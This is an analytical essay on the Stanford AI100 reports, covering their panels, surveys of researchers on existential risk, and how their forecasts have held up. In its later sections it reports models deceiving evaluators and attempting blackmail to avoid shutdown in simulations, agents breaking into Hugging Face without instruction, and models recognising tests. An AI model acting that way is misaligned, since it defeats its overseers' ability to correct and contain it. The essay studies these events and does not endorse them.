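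Two other members, Kitano and Shannon Vallor, differed more in what they expected of AI than in what they feared. In 2016 Kitano had proposed the AI Scientist challenge, which the panel adopted as one of its inspiring problems. Vallor, the only philosopher, had argued in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) that the direction of technology is now so hard to foresee that people need to cultivate better judgement and character. In a February 2021 essay for Noema, she denied that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, understood what it wrote. Neither work is mainly about people losing control of machines.

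Lyons had helped set up and direct the White House initiative that produced the October 2016 report. She later ran the Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies and charities whose subjects included safety-critical AI.

### Whether anyone specialised in the safety of advanced AI

Nobody on the 2016 panel worked mainly on long-term AI risk. Parkes had a safety grant but was mainly an expert on markets and incentives for computer systems. Hadfield came closest on the 2021 panel, though AI100 introduced her as a scholar of social norms, contracts and regulation, and alignment was only one of her interests. Still, she could explain the alignment problem from her own research, which nobody on the first panel was as well placed to do.

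There were specialists in long-term risk in both periods. In 2015 the committee could have asked Russell, whose textbook most AI students used, or Dietterich, who had been on the AAAI panel. By 2020 there were research groups at Berkeley, Oxford, OpenAI and DeepMind. AI100 hasn't published a list of the people it invited, so one of these specialists may have declined an invitation.

The absence of a specialist in long-term risk probably mattered more because of how the first panel divided its work. Hager wrote that each member had to give a view of progress from 2000 to 2030 in an area he or she already knew. With that method, a panel with experts on robots, health and speech will collect material on those subjects. It can omit a section on controlling advanced AI without anyone opposing one, because the topic is outside every member's field.

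Many passages in the 2021 report also match panel members' expertise. Finale Doshi-Velez worked on machine learning for healthcare, Ajunwa on hiring and workplace technology, and Levy on inequality and data, and the answer on dangers covers all of these subjects. Sloman had co-written a book on why people never think alone, and the panel's answer on human intelligence is largely about collective intelligence. Some of these matches may be coincidences, since bias in hiring was a prominent subject in 2021 and a different panel might have covered it too. But there are enough matches to suggest that members' expertise strongly influenced what the panel covered.

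### Julie Shah and the notes on the first report

Shah, an MIT roboticist who studies robots that work alongside people in factories and elsewhere, is the only person who helped write both reports. She put her name to a 2016 report that said superhuman robots are probably not even possible and a 2021 report that described growing concern about losing meaningful control. She may have changed her mind or accepted sentences that she wouldn't have written herself.

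She also led the work on the 2021 panel's notes to the 2016 report. Like the panel's summary, the notes leave out the finding about an imminent threat and the sentence on superhuman robots. They do comment on phrases close to both, and one note on the same page as the robot sentence is about parking.

The 2021 panel did discuss control in one note. Commenting on the 2016 committee's phrase "compatible with human cognition", it mentioned Russell's *Human Compatible* and defined the alignment problem as how to give powerful AI systems objectives consistent with human values. It added that the key to keeping such systems under humanity's control may begin with seeing them as aids to human intelligence, not replacements for it. The panel gave no argument for this, but it treated control as a problem that needs solving, which the 2016 panel never did.

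In another note, the 2021 panel qualified the first panel's plea for an open mind about AI. It was "less sanguine", and said that an attitude of building first and checking for benefits later had led to technology that harms vulnerable people and is hard to withdraw once other systems depend on it. The panel was drawing on existing products, but its point would apply even more strongly to a system that might resist being withdrawn.

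### How far membership explains the difference

The panel's membership probably shaped how the 2021 report treated present harms. Nine members came from outside computer science, including several who studied courts, workplaces or welfare offices. The panel therefore had people who could find cases of harm and see what was wrong with a purely technical remedy, which fits the report's attention to justice, labour and democracy. The Standing Committee had asked for the same emphasis, but a panel with the same makeup as the 2016 one would have had more trouble providing it.

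The explanation works much less well for long-term risk. The 2021 panel wrote that losing control was becoming more concerning, whereas a reader of only the earlier articles by Littman, Mitchell and Walsh would have expected another dismissal. Hadfield may have influenced this, since the accompanying sentence about misspecified objectives is close to her research, but Littman or a member of the committee may have written that sentence.

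The 2021 panel was considerably more varied in discipline than the 2016 panel but only slightly more varied in opinion, through Hadfield's work on alignment and perhaps Kitano's high expectations. People from seventeen disciplines could all have shared one opinion. The argument over superintelligence in 2014 and 2015 took place largely among people who worked on AI, with Russell on one side and Brooks on the other, so a panel of seventeen computer scientists could have represented it fully. Nobody on either panel had publicly argued, as Bostrom had, that controlling superintelligence was among the most important problems people face.

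Etzioni's reaction in 2021 also counts against the view that the change of members was decisive. He had been one of the firmest sceptics on the first panel, had no part in the second report, and praised it when it came out. If he was content with the new wording, the first panel might have been able to agree on something similar if the committee had asked about dangers directly.

Most members of both panels had no well-known public position on long-term risk, and the few who did may not have been the ones who cared most about the wording. Published opinions also don't show who proposed a sentence, who objected to it or who read the draft. Between 2016 and 2021 the panel's task and members both changed, and the field saw larger language models, Russell's book and more safety research. Two reports aren't enough to separate these influences. A panel with new members and the same standing questions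 would help, and AI100 recruited one for 2026.

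## Did the panels reflect what AI researchers believed?

Most panel members who had written about superintelligence were sceptics, which would be unremarkable if most AI researchers were too. Surveys suggest that in 2016 researchers largely shared the panel's view that superintelligence wasn't close, but far fewer of them thought it impossible, and many considered the control problem important.

### The exchange of autumn 2016

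Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the first panel, published a poll of AI researchers in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016, less than three weeks after the panel's report. *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the details. In March 2016, AAAI had sent a single question to 193 of its Fellows, who are honoured for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. It asked them when people would achieve superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

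| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only for a date and had inferred opinions about danger from the answers. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known advocates of work on controlling AI as someone who wasn't worried.

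Dafoe and Russell argued that a distant date is not a reason to ignore a danger. They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom himself thought that surveys of experts gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That headline would go a little too far, since someone can expect superintelligent AI without thinking it inevitable.

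Dafoe and Russell also cited a survey. Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). According to Dafoe and Russell, one group was the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This is direct evidence of concern, but it comes from at most a hundred people, and "on balance bad" includes outcomes far short of catastrophe.

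In his response of 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that claims about risk need data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he didn't answer the objection that he had asked only about timing. According to the online magazine Inverse, he thought it reasonable, though not urgent, to consider malevolent AI over a period of 50 or 100 years. He and Russell therefore disagreed more about when people should start work on the danger than about whether it existed.

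The poll supports the 2016 panel's claim that no threat was imminent, but not its remark that superhuman robots were probably impossible. Three-quarters of the Fellows who replied expected superintelligence eventually. AAAI sent out the question in March, and the panel was still revising its report that summer, so Etzioni may already have had these answers when the panel settled on the wording.

### What machine-learning researchers said in 2016

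Grace, Salvatier and colleagues did ask about danger in a larger survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning, and 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016.

The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, the researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. They also divided a 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median probabilities were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". These don't add up to 100% because each median was calculated separately.

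At least half of the researchers who answered therefore put the chance of an outcome about as bad as possible at 5% or more. They could still have agreed with the AI100 panel that the threat wasn't imminent, because the survey asked about the long run.

Grace and colleagues also showed respondents an excerpt from Russell's argument about the danger of highly advanced AI and asked what they thought of the problem he described.

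| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is it an important problem? | 39% important or among the most important in the field; 31% moderately important; 19% real but not important; 11% not a real problem |
| How valuable is it to work on it now, compared with other problems in the field? | 8% more valuable; 28% equally valuable; 63% less valuable |
| How much should society prioritise research on minimising AI's risks? | 48% more than now; 12% less |

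The most common view seems to have been that the problem was real but could wait. The AI100 panel's lack of interest in research on control fits the view of the 63% who thought other work was more valuable. The panel presented the danger as something from films and novels, which is closest to the view of the 11% who thought there was no real problem. The 48% who wanted more research on risks are harder to compare with the panel, because that research could include work on security and privacy, which the panel also wanted.

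The survey also found that respondents with undergraduate degrees from North America expected high-level machine intelligence in 74 years, while those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected it in 30. Not all members of the 2016 panel had been undergraduates in North America, but a mostly American panel would probably have predicted a later date than the field as a whole, even if nobody had considered members' opinions when choosing them.

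Neither survey came from a neutral party. Etzioni was a sceptic, while Dafoe co-wrote the larger survey, which Bostrom had inspired and the Future of Life Institute helped to fund. The larger survey is still much better evidence, because it included questions about danger, and its wording and checks for bias were published.

That survey covered only machine-learning researchers, while both AI100 panels included a broader range of experts. Toby Walsh, later a member of the 2021 panel, asked a wider group an almost identical question about timing. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, compared with 2057 among the machine-learning researchers. The three groups had similar expectations about timing, though they may have differed about danger.

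### The survey nearest to 2021, and later rounds

Katja Grace repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022, about a year after the second AI100 report. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes the main result on danger, a median estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The figure was the same in 2016 and 2022, so a survey in 2021 would probably have found something similar.

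| Fielded | Researchers | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5%, or 10% in one version of the question |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The 2021 panel thought general AI was still far off, and the typical researcher in 2022 would have agreed. The panel did not estimate the probability of losing control of AI, but it could have reported the 5% figure from 2016, with suitable caveats, in a single sentence.

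In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues extended the survey from two publication venues to six. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Expected dates also moved twelve years earlier in a single year, a change neither AI100 panel could have known about.

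AI Impacts carried out the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the results. The mean estimate of the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment was about 18%. Of the respondents, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Support for more AI safety research rose from 48% in 2016 to 72%. For the next five years, 34% wanted AI to develop faster, 34% wanted it to develop more slowly and 29% preferred the current pace.

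The same survey round supports the 2021 panel's decision to put other dangers before loss of control. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making it easier to spread false information, 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. But 46% is still a lot of concern about a subject the panel covered in two sentences, and the panel was also brief about disinformation.

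Portfolio also cites a different study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is compatible with the other results, because someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster later in the century may still worry more about deepfakes this year. The 2021 panel's question was closer to the open one, since it was about *pressing* dangers.

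### How wording and non-response affect the results

Small changes in a survey question can greatly change the answers. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when this would be true of every *occupation*. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years for tasks, but within 122 years for occupations. In December 2024 the gap was still 56 years. A panel could therefore have cited a credible figure to support calling general AI either distant or close.

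The question about extinction or severe disempowerment has a similar problem. It had three versions in 2023. The median answer was 5% for the version about AI in general and 10% for the version about people's inability to control future AI systems. The second figure should have been no higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the respondents were evidently not calculating precisely. The answers also cover more than extinction, since people could survive and still be permanently disempowered.

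An opinion article in Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, objected to the survey's framing of the extinction question and described critics' worry that such scenarios distract from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace responded to similar complaints by saying that half of the respondents in 2023 answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. She considers the estimates rough and doesn't claim they are reliable forecasts, but she thinks they show it was wrong to assume that people who work on AI aren't worried.

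Non-response biases a survey if the people who reply hold different opinions from those who don't. The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how large the effect of self-selection can be. People who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard were asked nearly the same question as the researchers in 2023. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers, though AI had also advanced in the two years between the surveys.

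Grace tried to avoid this by leaving risk out of the invitations and paying people to take part. In 2023, about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so the result can't be due to worried people being more likely to respond.

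The survey samples could still be biased. In 2016 the researchers who ignored the invitation had more citations on average than those who replied (4,528 against 2,741) and had been in the field longer (11.1 years against 8.6). Seniority and citations made little difference to when people expected high-level machine intelligence, but they might have affected how dangerous people thought it would be. That possibility matters when comparing the survey with AI100, which recruited many senior researchers. According to Portfolio, the 2024 sample probably also had too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

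### Would a random panel have included a worried researcher?

Suppose a share *p* of AI researchers hold a view, and 17 researchers are drawn at random. Each has a probability of 1 − *p* of not holding the view, so the probability that none of them holds it is (1 − *p*)<sup>17</sup>.

| Share of researchers with the view | Example from the surveys | Chance that a random panel of 17 has none of them |
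|---|---|---|
| 5% | Russell's problem is among the most important in the field (2016) | 42% |
| 8% | It is more valuable to work on it now than on other problems (2016) | 24% |
| 10% | | 17% |
| 20% | | 2% |
| 39% | It is at least an important problem (2016) | 0.02% |

The answer depends almost entirely on what counts as a worried view. If 5% of researchers put Russell's problem among the most important in the field, a random panel would include no such person about 40% of the time, and two random panels would both include none about 17% of the time. The fact that no panelist was known to hold that view is therefore weak evidence that the committee avoided people who did.

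If 39% of researchers held the milder view that Russell's problem was important, a random panel would typically have six or seven members who held it, and fewer than one in 4,000 random panels would have none. Non-response weakens this conclusion. But even if none of the researchers who ignored the survey agreed with Russell, the true share would be about 8%, and about three in four random panels would still include someone who did.

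So either some members of the 2016 panel thought the problem was important and the report didn't record their view, or the committee's way of recruiting had made such people less likely to be on the panel, and outsiders can't tell which.

The committee chose panel members for their expertise and already knew many of them. The calculation assumes random selection, so it is useful mainly as a standard of comparison. People who have worked together often have similar opinions, so seventeen colleagues give a narrower range of views than seventeen strangers. Even if AI100 had drawn the eight computer scientists and roboticists on the 2021 panel at random, there would have been a 66% chance that none of them held a given view shared by 5% of researchers.

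The lack of a safety specialist may also have affected the balance of opinion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Knowing the field may cause concern, or concerned people may read more about it. Grace found that people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, which suggests that the effect is not large everywhere.

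Even a panel representative of AI researchers might have written a report that left out some of their views. Seventeen people who have to sign the same text will tend to omit what only three or four of them believe, unless the report has a place for minority opinions.

### Expert opinion in 2026

Two studies from 2026 asked experts in more detail about the dangers of AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in research, industry, government and civil society. In three rounds between September and November 2025, they considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years.

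The experts' definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale to things such as democracy and privacy. If organisations and governments carried on as before, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design or the ability to spread itself. With practical, affordable precautions, that estimate fell to about 12%, and the estimate for misaligned AI fell from about 17% to 9%.

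These experts were probably more worried than AI researchers in general. Some had nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists in a risk tend to give higher estimates than people with a record of accurate forecasting. When all the experts could choose three main concerns from the full list, no risk got more than 27%. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, and the concentration of power came second.

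The other study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), set a much higher threshold. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people, or over 800 million. It asked about one scenario in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and another in which it can match or surpass the best people at both intellectual and physical work.

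| Catastrophe caused by AI | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. They gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The institute's superforecasters, people chosen for their accurate past predictions, gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%.

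The institute's estimates for 2030 are far below those of the Delphi study, mostly because a disaster has to be hundreds of times deadlier to count in the institute's table. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in the table. A small poll by Cybernews in October 2026 is closer to the surveys of AI researchers. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten of the poll's 103 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, but they most often ranked malicious use by people as the top danger for the next ten years.

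AI100 didn't ask either of its first two panels for a probability, so these figures can't be compared directly with either report. Someone who gave the institute's median answers in 2026 could have agreed with the 2016 panel that AI was no imminent threat to humankind and still put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 as high as one in ten if AI advances rapidly.

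## How have the two reports held up?

AI has not caused a catastrophe for humankind since 2016, but this only weakly supports the panels' calm. If the chance of such a catastrophe had been 1% every year, the chance of ten years without one would still have been about 90%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe hardly distinguish the two cases, so a check of the reports has to rely mainly on what the panels expected of the technology.

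Few of their claims had dates, but several are specific enough to compare with the position in November 2026.

| Claim | Report | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is no imminent threat to humankind. | 2016 | Held, if "imminent" meant the next few years |
| Machines with self-sustaining long-term goals are unlikely in the near future. | 2016 | Held at first. Now it depends on what counts as such a goal. |
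| AI will remain specialised (an assumption behind the advice on regulation). | 2016 | Failed |
| AI is highly unlikely to replace all human jobs within a generation. | 2016 | Holding |
| Larger models and more data may not be enough for major advances. | 2021 | Failed |
| The dominance of deep learning may be ending. | 2021 | No sign of it yet |
| Fully general AI is still far off. | 2021 | Disputed, since the panel gave no date or test |
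| Losing meaningful control becomes more concerning as AI advances. | 2021 | Supported, though the claim was modest |

### Machines with goals of their own

The 2016 panel did not explain how anyone would recognise a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent". A lenient test would only require a system to work on a task for hours or days and get round obstacles without a person choosing each step. A stricter test would require it to keep pursuing the goal after the task was over, even if people had lost interest or tried to change the goal.

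No system passed either test in the first few years after 2016, so the panel was right about the near future. By early 2026 many systems passed the easier one. AI companies now sell *agents*, language models that use tools such as a web browser and choose each step based on the last. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* reports that success on WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on realistic websites, rose from 15% in 2023 to 74.3% in early 2026. On MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, it rose from 17% in 2024 to roughly 65%. The models that set these scores, which newer ones have since overtaken, still failed about a third of the time on a test that involved talking to a customer and using software. Agents could therefore pursue a goal for some time, but not yet reliably.

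The stricter test is harder to apply. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), models in controlled simulations have tried to deceive their evaluators or blackmail fictional supervisors who were going to shut them down. This resembles the resistance to correction that Bostrom predicted, but researchers wrote the scenarios, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may have been continuing a familiar plot. The goal also lasted only as long as the simulation, so it was far from self-sustaining.

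A more serious case happened outside a simulation. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), OpenAI agents being tested without their usual safeguards in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to.

Even this doesn't refute the 2016 claim. The agents were trying to do well in an evaluation, and there is no good reason to think they had a purpose that would have outlasted it. But the incident makes the claim less reassuring than the panel found it. The panel had treated a machine's own lasting goals as the thing to worry about, and a temporary goal supplied by people was enough to cause the incident.

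Oren Etzioni's 2014 argument that intelligence doesn't by itself make a system autonomous is also still true, but companies have spent years adding autonomy because customers will pay for it.

The panel had also thought near-term systems unlikely to "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people". Infobae reports that, according to the 2026 panel, weapons in active conflicts have already carried out lethal attacks without a person taking part in the decision. This is close to what the earlier panel's words literally describe, although commanders chose to use the weapons, so the machines did not turn on their makers. The earlier panel had left this field out of its report.

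### An AI that did not stay specialised

The first report failed most clearly on the generality of AI. The panel knew of no "general purpose" AI in 2016, and two years later Grosz and Stone still called it science fiction. In November 2026 Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford computer scientist who chaired the third panel, said that since 2021 powerful general-purpose tools had become "an everyday reality, used by millions of people" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

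The 2016 panel preferred to regulate AI sector by sector. That approach has no obvious regulator for a single model that can draft a contract, write a program and discuss a diagnosis. Such models arrived years before 2030, the end of the period the panel was considering.

The panel's expectation of gradual progress is harder to judge. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and much of what followed came from making such networks larger. That progress could be called gradual, but the panel had hoped that gradual technical progress would give people time to adapt, and most people encountered the results suddenly when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

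Its forecast about jobs looks better. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which 2016 panel member Erik Brynjolfsson directs, studied workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In June 2026, their employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among people their age in less exposed work. Infobae also reports that a study by the AI company Anthropic found slower hiring of young people in such occupations but no rise in unemployment, and that Danish data showed no effect on pay or hours. These effects fall well short of the replacement of all human labour, though the generation the panel considered has many years left.

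### What the second panel expected of language models

The 2021 panel doubted that larger models and more data would be enough for major advances. ChatGPT came out fourteen months after its report, and the 2026 panel admits, according to Infobae, that the 2021 report did not predict it. Smith lists the 2026 panel's twelve takeaways, the first of which attributes the main advances of the past five years to scaling, the use of ever more computing power and data. Developing a leading model cost about $5 million in 2021, and training one costs close to $500 million in 2026.

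The panel knew that language models improved steadily with size, but research on that trend mostly measures how well a model predicts the next word. Nobody knew how much better the predictions had to get before a model could, for example, find a bug in a long program. A careful reader could accept the trend and still expect little practical benefit from continuing it. In a talk at Stanford on 18 November, Wooldridge discussed why people in the field had underestimated scaling, according to Stanford HAI's description.

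The 2021 panel may yet prove right about the limits of scaling. Its successor thinks the method is running short of good new data and becoming too expensive, and expects the next phase to depend more on better algorithms, smaller models and giving systems longer to reason. Another hundredfold increase would bring the cost of a single model to $50 billion. But the major advances came before any such limits took hold, and the newer reasoning models are still a form of deep learning. The new forecast also deserves some caution because this is the second panel in a row to expect less from scaling.

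The 2021 panel's view of general AI is harder to judge. The panel gave no date for fully general systems and thought they might need closer contact with the physical world. Yet the 2026 panel lists mathematics, software development and the creative industries among the fields once thought beyond AI's reach that it is already transforming. AI systems got that far without bodies, which counts against the strongest version of the 2021 view.

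A defender of that view can reply that these fields have an enormous written or digital record. A system that proves theorems might still be hopeless in an unfamiliar kitchen. The panel did not name a task that would settle the question.

Its *AI Scientist* challenge did set a date, calling for autonomous research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050. The 2026 panel cites the 2024 prizes in physics and chemistry as recognition of what AI has done for science. People chose the problems and won those prizes, so nobody has met the challenge yet, but 2050 looks less ambitious than it did.

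The 2021 panel was better at picking dangers than at forecasting technology. Its brief warning about realistic fakes was sound. According to Infobae's report on the new study, fake intimate images made without consent increased by 1,600% between 2023 and 2025. The FBI reports that Americans lost almost $21 billion to scams and internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before. The 2026 panel attributes much of the increase to AI, though the FBI's total doesn't separate out AI's share.

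The sentence about losing meaningful control has also held up well, partly because its claim was so weak that it is hard to imagine what could have proved it wrong. AI did become more capable and more widespread, and there is now more reason to worry about control.

Both panels underestimated how soon AI would become general. Their error weakens any argument that work on controlling AI can wait because experts think the relevant systems are distant. Sceptical forecasts about AI are not always wrong, though, and the 2021 panel could point to driverless cars as a case where enthusiasts had been mistaken.

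### From a breach of control to an existential risk

The July incident was a failure of containment but not a full loss of control. The agents did something their operators didn't want, though people could still stop them once they knew about it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a 220-page assessment by 100 contributing experts, came out in February, five months before the incident. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the work, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Transformer mentions early signs of models deceiving, cheating, and being aware of their own situation.

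Models can increasingly tell a test from real use, so researchers learn less from test results than they used to. A model that behaves well may do so only because it has recognised the test, and one that behaves badly may be reacting to an artificial situation that would never come up in practice.

Agents also create a more ordinary problem, because they act on their own and people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage. The German AI research centre DFKI makes the same point in *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026). According to AI Governance Tracker, current methods make failures rarer but not rare enough for high-stakes work. Such failures can do serious harm even if no system ever resists correction.

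Events in 2026 support the early steps of the argument for concern. Capable systems do find ways to reach a goal that their makers never intended, and this can happen outside a laboratory. The evidence also counts somewhat against Melanie Mitchell's 2019 objection that a very intelligent machine would have the common sense to know what nobody wanted. Today's language models can explain why blackmail is wrong, yet some have attempted it in simulations. Mitchell could reply that a model can recite a rule without understanding it, and that these models are far from the intelligence she was writing about.

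These events are much weaker evidence about extinction. To threaten humankind, a system would have to survive being discovered, hold on to money and computers while companies and governments tried to take them away, and find a way to do harm worldwide. No incident in 2026 came close to testing whether an AI system could do this.

Sceptics can find some support in the record. The faults appeared during tests, in systems too weak to do lasting damage, roughly as people who trust in gradual correction would have predicted. Their case now depends on developers fixing such faults before building much stronger systems, and on tests continuing to reveal them.

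The new evidence has therefore not settled the dispute about existential risk. On TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, Aaron Scher of MIRI said that superintelligent AI built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". TVW contrasts him with Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. LeCun thinks the biggest danger is that AI will be captured and centrally controlled, because AI will decide what information reaches people. Both fears could come true, since a few companies could control AI for years and then lose control of it. The break-in alone can't show whether Scher is right, because his claim is about systems nobody has built.

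### What members of the first two panels have said since

Some members have become more explicit about the danger. When the 2021 report came out, Gillian Hadfield, a member of that year's panel, said the first report had "only briefly addressed risks and challenges" and saw much greater concern as a key change, ActuIA reported. In 2024 she co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* in *Science* with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, including Sheila McIlraith, the present chair of AI100's Standing Committee. The paper warns of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems", a stronger warning than either of the first two panels gave.

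In 2023, Microsoft researchers including Eric Horvitz and Ece Kamar, a member of the 2016 panel, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, could reasonably count as an early and incomplete version of general AI. They didn't think it had motives of its own, but they described giving language models agency and intrinsic motivation as an important direction for research that would need great care over safety. Kamar's panel had taken comfort in machines' lack of lasting goals, which are similar to the motivation she and her colleagues were now discussing how to create.

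Others have remained sceptical. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Mitchell and LeCun argued against Bengio and Max Tegmark that AI research does not pose an existential threat. Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions in 2018 and has reviewed them every January since. He did not expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He may be wrong, but a prediction with a date can be checked much more fairly than one about "the near future".

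In February 2020, Etzioni similarly proposed signs that human-level AI was approaching. He called them canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas. They included AI doctors and driverless cars that match human drivers. He thought there would be ample time to design off-switches after the first one appeared. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so by his reasoning it may be time to start designing off-switches.

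Mitchell made her case in that debate and Etzioni proposed his canaries before the incidents of 2026, so neither was responding to them. The first two panels had 33 members in total. The few quoted here are among those who speak publicly about the subject, so their statements are a poor guide to how the other members' views have changed.

In 2021, Toby Walsh and Liz Sonenberg, a member of the Standing Committee, explained the project to general readers and wrote that the second report showed where AI was taking people (Sonenberg and Walsh 2021). Walsh then joined the panel that wrote the third report.

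### The third report

*AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI* came out on 10 November 2026 and is 127 pages long. Wooldridge's panel had twelve members, five fewer than each earlier panel. Besides Walsh, they included the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the best-known AI textbook with Stuart Russell.

The panel's tenth takeaway is that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", while existing ethical concerns need ever more attention. The takeaway includes no examples. Infobae links it to the July break-in and to Anthropic's decision in April to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found security flaws in every major operating system and browser. So the panel most likely meant systems that escape their limits or can attack computers with great skill.

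The sixth takeaway fits this reading. It describes cybersecurity as a major area of risk for the abuse of AI and as an area where powerful AI systems might themselves cause harm. The 2021 panel's answer on dangers was nearly all about people misusing AI or applying it badly. The risks of science fiction may also include military AI, because the panel wrote that it had gone from speculation to a transformative force in active conflicts.

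None of the twelve takeaways mentions extinction or uses the phrase "loss of control". This is weak evidence of what the full report contains, since the 2021 panel's summary also left out its sentences on control, and a list of headlines can't cover everything in 127 pages. In the tenth takeaway, though, the 2026 panel gave such risks more prominence than either earlier panel had.

The wording is striking because the 2016 panel had associated the danger with fiction, as had Michael Littman before he chaired the second panel. The tenth takeaway contains no claim that the worst fears have come true, but a link with fiction is no longer a reason to avoid the subject.

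The new report also covers an experiment, published in Nature in 2025, that shows another way a badly specified goal does harm. When people could delegate a task to an AI system by giving it only a general aim, such as making more money, the share who acted honestly fell from 95% to as little as 12%. The vague aim seems to have helped people get a dishonest result without asking for it, whereas engineers usually worry that a vague objective will produce a result nobody wanted.

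Continuing a theme of the 2021 report, the 2026 panel wrote that people have had little say in how AI is developed, and argued for treating its deployment as a collective choice. But people can only make such a choice while they can still reverse it, which requires the control that the July incident called into question.

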